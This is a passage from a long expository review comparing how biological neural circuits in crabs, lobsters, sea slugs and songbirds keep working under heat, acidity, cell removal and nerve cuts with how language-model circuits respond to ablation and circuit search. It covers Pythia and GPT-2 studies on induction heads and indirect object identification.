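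Among the one-spike neurons that Golowasch and colleagues simulated, neuron 3 has a sodium conductance of 50 and a potassium conductance of 100. If its sodium conductance rose to 400 and nothing else changed, both conductances would be high, and the neuron would probably fire several spikes per burst. Neuron 1 fires one spike with the same sodium conductance of 400, but only because its potassium conductance is 20. For neuron 3 to fire one spike again, its potassium conductance would have to fall by about four-fifths.

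The order of the changes matters too. If the potassium conductance falls first, neuron 3 passes through the settings of neuron 2, where both conductances are low, and can keep firing single spikes until it reaches the settings of neuron 1. If both conductances change together at a steady rate, the neuron crosses the space between the arms of the L and fires extra spikes there. Which route a living cell would take, if either, depends on how it regulates its channels.

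## Stress, cell removal and recovery in living nervous systems

A living circuit's response to a disturbance depends partly on how much time it has to adjust. When the temperature rises suddenly, a crab's pyloric circuit has only minutes and must rely on the channels and synapses it already has. After an experimenter cuts a nerve, the circuit has days, which is long enough for its cells to make new channels.

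### Heat

The crab *Cancer borealis* cannot regulate its body temperature, and the water around it can warm or cool by 10°C in a day. Heat speeds up every process in a neuron, but by different amounts. Physiologists describe the effect with Q10, the factor by which a rate grows when the temperature rises by 10°C. If an inward current with a Q10 of 2 balances an outward current with a Q10 of 3 at 11°C, the outward current will be 1.5 times as large as the inward one at 21°C and 2.25 times as large at 31°C. Warming also changes how fast real channels open and close, so a circuit could easily lose its rhythm.

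For *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) kept 32 crabs at 7, 11 or 19°C for at least three weeks. They then dissected out the stomach's nervous system and warmed it from 7 to 31°C in 4°C steps. Up to 23°C, the circuits behaved much alike. The rhythm sped up about fourfold over this range, but the phases at which the neurons fired hardly changed.

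Above 23°C, the circuits failed at different temperatures and in different ways. In one crab, LP fell silent for long stretches while PD and PY kept bursting. In another, PD and LP went quiet while PY fired continuously. Some circuits alternated between a normal rhythm and no rhythm, and a few still had a good rhythm at 31°C. Every circuit in the study produced a robust rhythm again when cooled to 11°C.

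Tang and colleagues argue that circuits with similar parameters should fail in similar ways, so the variety of failures is evidence that the parameters differ. They heated one circuit to 31°C twice, and it failed in much the same way both times, which suggests that the type of failure was a property of that circuit and not an accident. The statistical evidence is less consistent. Differences between animals in the relative timing of some pairs of neurons grew with temperature in the crabs kept cold and those kept warm, but not significantly in the nine kept at 11°C.

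Similar variety appeared in the pacemaker alone. *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* describes 14 pacemakers that researchers isolated with a drug and heated to 31°C. Three sped up throughout, seven stopped, and four levelled off or slowed down. Some lost their oscillation gradually and others abruptly.

A simple model with one inward current, one outward current and a leak reproduced both kinds of failure. When heat sped up every part of the model by the same factor, the oscillation only became faster. When heat affected the opening of the outward channels more than the conductances, as measurements suggest it does, the oscillation stopped above a critical temperature. Versions of the model that behaved alike at 11°C diverged widely when heated, and their settings at 11°C determined how they failed.

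However, the hidden differences could be small even when circuits fail in different ways. One isolated pacemaker, held at 35°C, switched repeatedly between full bursting and silence although the experimental conditions stayed the same. Near such a transition, a very small difference could determine whether and how a circuit fails. Measurements of conductances in individual crabs are better evidence that the differences are large.

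The failures also occur in intact animals and in other species. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* reports that the pyloric rhythm of nine intact crabs sped up and then broke down intermittently as they were warmed from 11 to 28°C. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* reports that in the shore crab *Carcinus maenas*, the neurons' behaviour at 35°C varied dramatically between animals, and the rhythm resumed on cooling.

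Keeping the crabs at different temperatures for three weeks also affected their rhythm, but only under stress. The cold- and warm-kept crabs had nearly the same rhythm at test temperatures up to 23°C, but at 31°C the rhythm of the cold-kept crabs was much less regular than that of the warm-kept crabs. Tang and colleagues suggest that warmth had shifted the conductances further from the point of failure. They did not measure the conductances, but if they are right, a circuit can move from one working combination to another without any visible change in its normal output.

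### Acidity and combined stress

Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, changed the acidity of the fluid around 15 stomatogastric ganglia. They started at the normal pH of 7.8 and moved in 15-minute steps to either 5.5, which is strongly acidic for a nervous system, or 10.4, which is strongly alkaline. The rhythm generally survived from pH 6.1 to 8.8, a roughly 500-fold range of hydrogen ion concentration. Outside this range the animals differed more, although 14 of the 15 ganglia stopped firing at pH 5.5.

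In other animals, moderate acidity can weaken sodium, calcium and potassium currents by up to 60%. If crab channels are similarly sensitive, the effects on different channels must largely offset one another for the rhythm to survive. This compensation would need no sensor and no adjustment, because opposing currents would weaken together. But nobody had measured how sensitive crab channels are, and they might be unusually tolerant of acidity.

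Haley and colleagues used a drug to cut cells off from most of their synaptic input, and the results give some evidence that the parts of the circuit change more than the whole. LP fired significantly more slowly at pH 6.1 and 8.3 than at pH 7.8, although the full circuit tolerated both of those values. In one preparation, PD lost most of its slow oscillation at pH 6.7, but this was not typical, since PD's average burst frequency fell significantly only at pH 5.5.

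A circuit's channels are a poor predictor of how it will respond to stress. The crab's cardiac ganglion, which drives the heart, expresses almost the same channel genes as the stomatogastric ganglion, but only 6 of 15 cardiac ganglia became less rhythmic at pH 5.5. In alkaline fluid, however, the cardiac rhythm failed more readily than the pyloric rhythm. The difference may come from how the circuits are connected. The cardiac ganglion relies on excitation from its pacemaker cells, whereas the pyloric circuit in the stomatogastric ganglion relies on rebound from inhibition.

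A circuit that seems to have compensated fully for one stress may tolerate less of another. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, warmed pyloric circuits in steps of two degrees at normal, acidic and alkaline pH. The rhythms differed little across pH levels until they were close to failing, but they failed at lower temperatures when the pH was extreme.

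Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues studied how rhythms fail. They divided recordings from 426 crabs into 20-second segments, used an algorithm to place similar firing patterns near each other on a map, and labelled the regions by hand. Among roughly 2,000 transitions between patterns during heat, extreme pH or excess potassium, none went directly from a regular rhythm to silence. The circuits always passed through intermediate patterns, such as one in which LP skipped bursts while PD continued.

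Burst timing became steadily more variable before the rhythm broke down in acidic fluid or excess potassium, but not before it broke down in heat or alkaline fluid. The pH results came from only six crabs, so they may not hold for the species. Still, the circuit can evidently fail in several ways, and its response to one stress may not predict its response to another.

### Removing single cells

Heat and acidity affect every cell at once, so the closest biological match to ablating an attention head is killing one identified neuron. In 1979, John Miller and Allen Selverston published a way to do this by injecting a fluorescent dye into a neuron and shining intense blue light on it. The light killed the filled cell within minutes and left its neighbours alive. They used this method to remove individual neurons from the pyloric circuit of the spiny lobster *Panulirus interruptus*.

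All the neurons fire in bursts while they are connected. When Miller and Selverston isolated them from their partners, AB still fired in bursts, but PD and LP fired continuously. This difference between AB and PD was not visible in the intact rhythm, in which they always fire together. Judith Eisen and Eve Marder later used the same technique to separate the synapses of AB from those of PD, and found that the two neurons release different transmitters.

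Whether AB is essential to the pyloric rhythm should depend on whether the nerve that brings neuromodulators from other ganglia is still attached. These neuromodulators allow PD and several other pyloric neurons to generate bursts of their own, so a rhythm can continue without AB. Soon after this input is lost, PD, LP and PY can no longer burst on their own in some lobsters, and killing AB should then stop the rhythm.

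Losing LP affects the pacemaker much less. The drug picrotoxin blocks the synapses that use glutamate, including the one from LP to PD, which is the pacemaker's only feedback. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, the isolated pacemaker kept cycling, and its frequency at different temperatures was statistically indistinguishable from that of intact circuits. The comparison used different groups of crabs, so it could have missed a modest effect within each animal. The drug also blocked AB's inhibition of LP and PY, so these neurons usually fired continuously.

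| What is lost | Pacemaker (AB and PD) | Rest of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| AB, with modulatory input intact | PD may continue to burst | May still follow PD |
| AB, soon after loss of modulatory input | PD unlikely to burst alone | Unlikely to burst |
| LP's feedback to PD | Keeps cycling at about the same rate | LP and PY still receive inhibition from AB and PD |
| All glutamate synapses | Keeps cycling at about the same rate | LP and PY usually fire continuously |

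The entries for AB are inferences from what each cell can do alone, and the entry for LP's feedback combines the drug result with the wiring. The failures in heat are consistent with these entries. In one crab at 27°C, LP fell silent while PD and PY continued to burst. In another, PD and LP fell silent and PY fired continuously. But heat had also changed the cells that kept firing, so neither case isolates the effect of losing the silent cells.

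LP is a motor neuron, so without it the muscle it controls would no longer contract with each cycle. LP also inhibits PY, so its loss should change when PY fires. An experimenter who measured only the frequency of the rhythm would miss both effects and might conclude that LP is unimportant. Similarly, a researcher who scores an ablation in a language model by a single logit may miss a head's contributions to anything that logit does not measure.

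Killing a neuron also differs from ablating a head, which leaves earlier heads unchanged. Electrical synapses let current flow both ways between AB and the PDs. If the PDs die, AB loses their signals and no longer has to supply current to them, which can immediately change its own oscillation.

### Recovery after a nerve is cut

Modulatory input reaches the stomatogastric ganglion through one nerve, so an experimenter can remove all of it with a single cut, an operation called decentralization. Thoby-Brisson and Simmers (1998), in *Neuromodulatory Inputs Maintain Expression of a Lobster Motor Pattern-Generating Network*, did this in the lobster *Jasus lalandii*. The pyloric neurons soon stopped bursting and the circuit fell silent, but the rhythm gradually returned over three to five days in culture. It was slower than before, but the neurons fired in a similar three-phase pattern.

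The severed ends of the input axons remained in the ganglion and might have kept releasing modulators. To rule this out, the researchers let the cut axons take up dye and then killed the ends with light, and the rhythm still returned.

They then tested whether the recovery required low activity. The rhythm still returned in ganglia that they had kept continuously active with a drug, and in others that they had kept depolarized with extra potassium, so low activity was not necessary. It also returned when they had blocked all spikes, so the cells did not need to fire to recover. Thoby-Brisson and Simmers conclude that the modulatory input normally keeps the circuit dependent on it, and that losing the input for long enough releases the neurons' own ability to generate a rhythm.

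This resembles the release of an opposing component in a language model, because the input both drives the rhythm and suppresses an alternative way of producing it. But self-repair happens within a single forward pass, while the lobster's neurons take much longer because they have to change physically. Thoby-Brisson and Simmers (2000), in *Transition to Endogenous Bursting After Long-Term Decentralization Requires De Novo Transcription*, found that the neurons recover only if they can make new RNA from their genes during a critical period.

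The recovered circuit differs from the original. In Thoby-Brisson and Simmers (2002), *Long-Term Neuromodulatory Regulation of a Motor Pattern–Generating Network*, the chemical synapses were up to 50% weaker several days after the cut. Some potassium currents in PD had shrunk, while an inward current that switches on when the voltage drops had grown. PD, LP and PY neurons could now oscillate even when isolated from the rest of the circuit, which none of them could do shortly after the cut.

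These experiments follow one system as it changes from one set of conductances to another that produces a similar rhythm, which a comparison of finished circuits cannot do. They also show how a knockout could have different effects at different times. Soon after the nerve is cut, PD cannot burst without AB, but after several days it can, so killing AB then would probably do less damage.

### Whether crabs recover too

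In the crab *Cancer borealis*, the evidence for recovery is disputed. Luther, Robie and colleagues, in *Episodic bouts of activity accompany recovery of rhythmic output*, reported that a rhythm that had slowed or stopped resumed after a day or more without modulatory input. Bouts of activity lasting 40 to 900 seconds began several hours after the input was cut. Eve Marder and Jorge Golowasch were both co-authors, but their laboratories later reached opposite conclusions about how well the circuit recovers.

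Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, a study from Marder's laboratory, first measured how much of the rhythm is lost when the nerve is cut or blocked. In 115 preparations, the average frequency fell from 1.2 to 0.52 cycles per second within half an hour, and only nine preparations stopped completely. Earlier papers had often shown silent circuits because drugs that restore the rhythm have a more obvious effect on them, which gave the impression that silence was the usual result.

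The researchers then recorded continuously from 19 cut and 9 intact preparations for six days. The cut preparations remained slower and more variable, and neither their frequency nor their phases returned towards normal. Bouts of faster activity became more common with time but did not lead to stable recovery.

Hamood and colleagues also tested the definition of recovery that Luther and colleagues had used, a strong and stable rhythm for at least five hours. They took the fastest five-hour stretch from each cut preparation. The rhythm's frequency and phases in these stretches were no different from those of circuits recorded half an hour after the cut, so a preparation could meet this definition without having recovered.

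They also found that replacing the fluid in the dish once a day made the rhythm faster, sometimes for several hours. A researcher who took a short recording after changing the fluid could mistake this for recovery. However, most of the circuits in the study never fell silent, and Hamood and colleagues acknowledge that a longer or more complete loss of activity might be needed to trigger a full response.

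More-Potdar and Golowasch (2023), in *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal*, again found recovery. Fluid from a two-litre reservoir circulated continuously past the ganglion, so daily replacements cannot explain their result. In six preparations that they kept at 12°C, the phases and frequency were lower eight hours after the cut but had largely or partly recovered by 24 hours. A larger experiment included brief tests at temperatures from 9 to 30°C. Its average frequencies at 12°C, in cycles per second, were:

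| Time | Nerve intact | Nerve cut |
|---|---|---|
| Start, before any cut | 1.34 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 hours | 1.27 | 0.36 |
| 6 hours | 1.14 | 0.33 |
| 24 hours | 0.92 | 0.48 |

The frequency rose between 6 and 24 hours, but only to about half that of the intact preparations, which had also slowed down. The rise was statistically significant only in the tests at 18°C. The final value of 0.48 is close to the 0.52 that Hamood and colleagues measured half an hour after the cut. On frequency, the two laboratories may disagree less about how the circuit behaves after a day than about whether that behavior counts as recovery.

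The phases are better evidence. At most temperatures from 9 to 18°C, they were indistinguishable from those of intact preparations by 24 hours. More-Potdar and Golowasch argue that the phases matter more than the frequency, because the stomach muscles have to contract in the right order but not at a fixed rate. However, Hamood and colleagues also measured phases and saw no return to normal in six days.

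More-Potdar and Golowasch also tested whether the circuit had regained its heat tolerance. For each preparation, they calculated how much the phases varied between 9 and 30°C. This variation increased after the cut and then fell. By 24 hours, it was indistinguishable from that of intact preparations for two of the three phases they measured, but not for the start of LP's burst. Between 9 and 18°C, it was indistinguishable for all three.

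This recovery may look more complete than it was, for two reasons. The phases of intact preparations also became more variable over the day, although the increase from the start was not statistically significant, so the cut preparations needed less recovery to match them. Also, only 15 to 21 of the 30 cut preparations, depending on the temperature, provided measurements at 24 hours, partly because some had stopped cycling. The average may therefore describe the most robust circuits. Even so, variation fell in the cut preparations while it rose in the intact ones, which general deterioration cannot explain.

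The immediate effect of the cut differs between species. In the American lobster, according to *Mutual Suppression of Proximal and Distal Axonal Spike Initiation*, the follower neurons fall silent while AB and PD continue to cycle slowly. The clear recovery in *Jasus* began from complete silence, whereas most crab circuits kept a slow rhythm. This difference might explain why the results differ, but Hamood and colleagues found no sign that the crab circuits that slowed most recovered better.

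### Adding a potassium current

Removing the modulatory input changes many currents at once, so it is hard to tell which change offsets which. In *Activity-Independent Homeostasis in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, MacLean, Zhang and colleagues (2003) changed a single current by injecting neurons of the spiny lobster's stomatogastric ganglion with RNA for a potassium channel called Shal. The channel carries a brief outward current that delays firing, so a neuron with more Shal channels should fire later and less.

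The outward potassium current grew considerably, but the neurons' firing hardly changed because the inward current that switches on when the voltage drops had grown in proportion and offset it. When the researchers blocked this inward current with a drug, the effect of the extra potassium current appeared. Without the drug, they might have concluded that the potassium current had little influence on firing.

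To test whether the neurons were detecting and correcting a change in their firing, MacLean and colleagues injected RNA for a mutant Shal channel that passes no current. The inward current still grew, although there was no extra outward current to offset. The cells therefore seem to link the production of the two channels directly, without monitoring their own activity. This link stabilizes firing only when the added channel works, and with the mutant channel it pushes the neuron away from its normal balance.

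The experiment helps explain why conductances vary together across crabs. If a cell makes two opposing channels in a fixed proportion, animals can differ widely in both and still have similar rhythms. *Activation of high and low affinity dopamine receptors generates a closed loop* notes that many cells maintain such ratios, and describes another way to maintain them in the spiny lobster, where dopamine alters one current and the resulting change in activity alters a second current until the ratio is restored. Cells can thus maintain a ratio with or without feedback from their activity, and we can't tell which they use from the ratio alone.

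### The same cut in different sea slugs

The crab experiments suggest that hidden differences determine how a circuit fails, but they don't identify those differences. *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility to a neural injury* (Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz, 2014) identifies such differences in the sea slug *Tritonia diomedea*. The study examined the circuit that makes the slug swim away from predators by bending its body back and forth. Cutting a nerve that connects the two sides of the brain impaired the swimming pattern badly in some animals and only slightly in others, although all had swum normally before.

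The severity depended on where in one particular neuron the spikes began. This location depended on the strength of an inhibitory synapse onto the neuron, which varied between animals without affecting normal swimming.

The researchers then changed the strength of this synapse with a dynamic clamp, in which a computer reads a neuron's voltage and injects the current that a stronger or weaker synapse would produce. This made the impairment after the cut correspondingly larger or smaller but did not affect the normal pattern. The experiment shows that the synapse caused the difference in vulnerability, which a correlation alone could not establish.

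As with Bernard's imagined channel blocker, the average result would be misleading. Recording normal swimming in advance would not identify the animals that cope well with the cut, but measuring the synapse would help, so the variation between animals is predictable if an experimenter knows what to measure.

### Silencing and lesions in songbirds

In all the cases so far, recovery can make a part seem less important than it was. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* that silencing a part briefly, to measure the effect before the system can adapt, can be misleading too.

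Zebra finches learn a song from an adult tutor and then sing it in nearly the same form for life. A brain region called Nif sends signals to HVC, which is essential for producing the song. The song broke down immediately when Nif was temporarily silenced, but after Nif was permanently destroyed, the song was disrupted at first and recovered within days. Similarly, briefly silencing rats' motor cortex badly disrupted a learned movement, although rats can perform the movement again after permanently losing that area.

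If Nif supplied instructions for the song that no other region had, the birds should not have been able to sing normally without it. The researchers instead attributed the immediate effect to a disturbance in HVC's activity. Silencing Nif caused this disturbance, and after a permanent lesion it faded over the same days in which the song recovered. HVC may need steady input from Nif to keep working, and may adjust its own excitability when that input disappears. In that case, the song's pattern was already in HVC and the regions after it before the lesion.

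The song could also have recovered because other regions took over something that Nif contributes in a healthy bird. The recovery alone does not exclude this, because the song could be normal a week later whether Nif had never supplied the pattern or another region had learned to supply it. The recordings from HVC favour the explanation that Nif never supplied it, since HVC's activity returned to normal together with the song, but timing alone is not proof.

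A permanent lesion can make a region look unimportant because the rest of the brain has time to compensate for its loss. Acute silencing avoids that problem, but it can make a region look responsible for a skill when silencing it has only disrupted another region that produces the skill. Comparing the two methods helps, especially if the experimenter also records from downstream regions.

An ablated language model is always like the bird whose Nif has just been silenced, because its weights do not change and it has no time to adjust. The spoofing that Li and Janson describe is a similar problem, because the replacement value causes errors in later components that are then attributed to the ablated component.

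*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups the songbird result with self-repair as cases where the effect of an intervention reflects both the part and the response of the rest of the system. Removing a head understates its contribution when later heads compensate for the loss, while silencing Nif overstates Nif's contribution when HVC falters without its usual input.

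## Different circuits for the same behaviour in trained networks

In machine learning, the closest counterpart to the pyloric parameter search is comparing separately trained networks that perform the same task. Researchers have also found several circuits within a single network that can each perform the same task on their own. Those findings are harder to interpret because circuit-search programs can return a different circuit on each run, even if the network has only one way of doing the task.

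### Different weights, identical function

Two networks can have different weights and still compute exactly the same function. A simple artificial neuron multiplies its input *x* by a weight *w*₁, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by a second weight *w*₂:

output = *w*₂ × max(0, *w*₁*x*)

If *w*₁ is 1 and *w*₂ is 6, an input of 2 gives an output of 12, and swapping the two weights gives the same output. Multiplying *w*₁ by any positive number and dividing *w*₂ by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so every pair of positive weights whose product is 6 computes the same function. These pairs lie on a curve, so averaging two of them can fail, as it did for the one-spike neurons. The average of (1, 6) and (6, 1) is (3.5, 3.5), which gives about twice the output.

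Transformers can also behave identically with different weights. An attention head scores earlier tokens by multiplying a query vector by a key vector, so doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves every score unchanged. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, also leaves the network's output unchanged.

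No input can reveal these differences, and neither can a knockout, because removing the neuron has the same effect whichever weights it has. Pyloric circuits with different conductances are not equivalent in this strict sense, because heat or a change in voltage can make them behave differently. The two versions of the artificial neuron respond differently only when the weights themselves change. Adding 1 to *w*₁ doubles the output of the neuron with weights 1 and 6, but raises the output of the other by only a sixth.

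Networks can also behave the same way while working differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks that give the same outputs with the same probabilities after a fixed delay. The input reaches the output along a single path in one network, but passes through all the other units in the second. Experiments that only set the input and read the output after that delay can't distinguish the networks with any number of trials. Recordings from one interior unit can distinguish them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

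### Networks trained separately

He and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training leads to different mechanisms. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence had contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find the hidden units that carried this information, they copied the activations of chosen units from a run on one sequence into a run on another and checked whether the output followed the copied activations. The smallest set of units for which it did so more than 90% of the time contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

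They then applied the same test to indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2-small and in five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. In GPT-2-small the smallest sufficient set had three attention heads, while each of the other five models had exactly one pair of heads that sufficed.

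These counts are a coarse measure of mechanism, because two networks may work in nearly the same way and still fall on opposite sides of a threshold. When He and colleagues raised the required success rate from 90% to 95%, some of the five models still needed two heads but others needed three. In one model, the count at the 95% threshold rose from two to three and then fell back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed about the same.

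Bali and colleagues compared individual heads. They trained 50 copies of each of several small transformers and five copies of GPT-2-small, changing only the random seed. They matched every head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another copy, so that heads that had swapped positions would still match. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models diverged more in their middle layers.

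In the later layers, the heads that varied most between copies tended to matter more to the model than other heads in the same layer. The residual stream varied much less between copies than the heads did, possibly because the copies do similar work overall but divide it differently among their heads. The comparison of heads covered only where they attend, not what they write to the stream, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

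*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also provides evidence for consistency. It describes maps of how the attention heads of a small model respond to different kinds of token. The large-scale structure of these maps was very similar in four models trained from different seeds. However, the researchers studied only one of the four closely and could not explain the smaller differences they saw.

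### Comparisons between model families

Models from the same family also seem to solve IOI in much the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite earlier studies which found that two sizes of GPT-2 share one circuit and that Pythia models of all sizes share another. They tested this with a measure that does not require working out what a circuit does. They made variants of each model by altering components outside its known circuit, which should leave its method of solving the task unchanged, and checked whether the model's internal states were closer to those of its own variants or to those of a different model. A score of 1 means that the two were equally likely to be closer, and a score of 0 means that the model's own variants were always closer.

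The average score was 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. The measure had also distinguished six known algorithms in transformers that Sun and Toneva built for a simple task. But pretrained models in the same family share training data and much of their design as well as their circuits, so their internal states could be similar for reasons unrelated to how they solve IOI.

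Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found much less agreement among three models with about a billion active parameters (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B). Xu selected groups of heads by their attention patterns and mean-ablated each group. On IOI, the group whose ablation lowered accuracy most was heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia (by 82 percentage points), heads that attend to the repeated name in OLMo (32 points) and name movers in OLMoE (18 points). Across four tasks, no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had both the same most important group and a comparable effect.

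Self-repair could explain some of this disagreement, because Xu measured total effects. Xu ablated the heads in Pythia that attend to the correct name, found that accuracy rose by 7 points, and concluded that these heads merely correlate with the answer. But the same reasoning would lead to the wrong conclusion about the name movers in GPT-2-small. Two models could therefore share a mechanism and differ only in how well they compensate for its loss.

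The three models also differ in training data or architecture, so their differences can't be attributed to the random seed. Xu also reports that GPT-2-small preferred the correct name on only 57% of the prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. Nobody has explained this discrepancy, which makes it harder to compare Xu's results with the earlier work on IOI.

### Several explanations of one toy network

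A single network can also have more than one explanation. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Méloux's team trained MLPs to compute logical functions of true-or-false inputs. They tried both of the usual ways to explain a network: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then locating it in the network.

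Neither approach gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the internal states of the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that the available evidence fits more than one explanation.

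The researchers enumerated all the candidates, so an unstable search cannot have caused this result. The result still doesn't show that each network ran several algorithms at once, because the criteria for a valid explanation may be too weak to exclude wrong ones.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

A language model has too many possible circuits to enumerate, so researchers rely on search programs. Makou and colleagues examined whether circuits that look different work differently. They gave Pythia models five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The models had to continue with the target word.

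The researchers varied only how common the words were. They divided words into four bands by frequency in the training data, each with 703 words and the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition drew on all four bands. For each condition, they ran three searches, each with newly drawn words, in each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits.

The search program, ACDC, tests edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. One edge at a time, it replaces the output with the value from a corrupted input, in which the repeated words are random, and deletes the edge if the model's prediction barely changes. In the largest model, the final circuits kept 2.8% of the edges on average. In all 75 cases, removing a circuit's edges from the full model reduced the model's accuracy to zero or nearly zero.

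Circuits from different bands looked different. The table gives the overlap between each pair of circuits, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges across both.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
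| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

Changing the frequency band had a small but statistically reliable effect on the circuits found. Most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with frequency, since two searches within the same band gave quite different circuits.

The circuits also worked outside the bands they came from. In the four larger models, circuits from the two bands of rarer words were 92% to 97% accurate on the two bands of more common words. Circuits from the bands of more common words were only 72% to 92% accurate on rarer words, probably because they were smaller and lacked some useful edges.

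Makou and colleagues then tested the edges that appeared in only one condition. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those unique to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy almost as much on the other bands (by 0.733) as on that band (by 0.756), whereas adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 0.010. About nine in ten of the unique edges appeared in only one of the three searches for their band.

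Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges common to all five recovered much less, as the table shows. This would happen if some steps of the computation could use either of two edges. If some searches keep edge A and the others keep edge B, every circuit can perform the step, but the set of edges common to all circuits contains neither.

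The shared edges also suggest a single mechanism. Transformers typically copy a repeated sequence with two kinds of attention head. One records at each token which token came before it, and the other, called an induction head, uses these records to find what followed the current token earlier in the text. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were in the core shared by all five conditions.

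A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The circuits differed but worked across bands, and edges from most conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger on this task, so that pattern may be specific to copying.

### Single edges or whole components

Makou and colleagues scored their circuits in two ways. In an edge-level evaluation, only the edges that the search selected carry their normal signals. In a source-level evaluation, any component with at least one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges. For example, if the search selected the edge from head A to head B, A also sends its normal output to every other later component.

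Across the five models, the edges common to all conditions had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 when evaluated at edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. In the largest model, source-level accuracy was 0.85 higher. Most studies use something close to source-level evaluation, which can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete and two circuits look more alike than their edges are.

Ablating a whole head is also a source-level intervention, because it removes the head's signal to every later component at once. It can show that a head matters without showing which of its connections matter.

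### Whether the method could detect different mechanisms

The similar performance across bands would mean little if the tests could not detect a real difference, so Makou and colleagues checked the tests by training ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads disrupted only the copying, while ablating MLPs disrupted only the memorized answers.

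In these six models, the circuits for the two rules had an average overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. A circuit for one rule was 58% accurate on the other. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they rely on different types of component. It could miss subtler differences within the same heads.

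Makou and colleagues also copied the model's internal state from a run on one band into a run on another. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, whichever bands they combined. This worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer. The result is good evidence that answers take the same form across bands, but weaker evidence that the model finds them the same way.

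The circuits for common and rare words were largely interchangeable. The one clear effect of frequency on processing was that predictions settled later in the network for rarer words, and this delay was greater in larger models. Makou and colleagues do not know why.

They compare the variety of circuits with biological degeneracy in Edelman and Gally's sense, but recognize that it could have several explanations. The search may be unstable. A model may contain several minimal sets of edges that give the same result. Or it may have several independent pathways, like a nervous system in which different groups of neurons do the same job. Their experiments provide direct evidence for the first two explanations. Independent pathways remain possible, and testing for them would require selectively ablating the different circuits.

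### Circuits with almost no edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that one model can contain many circuits for the same task with almost nothing in common. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could perform IOI with all edges outside it set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and were both 100% accurate, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both.

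This overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. The sizes they report imply about 32,500 possible edges, so two random circuits of the same size would share about 46.

The two circuits also don't seem to be independent. When the researchers removed the first one from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the missing edges were important to both circuits, or the rest of the model interfered.

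In 20 searches for different circuits with the overlap penalty, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared at least once appeared every time. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. But by chance, no edge should appear in all 20 circuits, and those 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate. These results fit the shared core that Makou and colleagues found better than the small overlap suggests.

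The researchers then reduced the 11 edges to three, forming a path that was 86.7% accurate. It runs from the input through the first MLP to attention head 10.7 and on to the output. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppressing head, which works against the correct name in the intact model. With everything else set to zero, nothing directs the head's attention, so it probably attends to all tokens equally. It would then suppress the wrong name more strongly because that name occurs twice in the sentence, leaving the correct name ahead. If so, the path reaches the right answer differently from the intact model, and its accuracy alone cannot show how the model normally performs the task.

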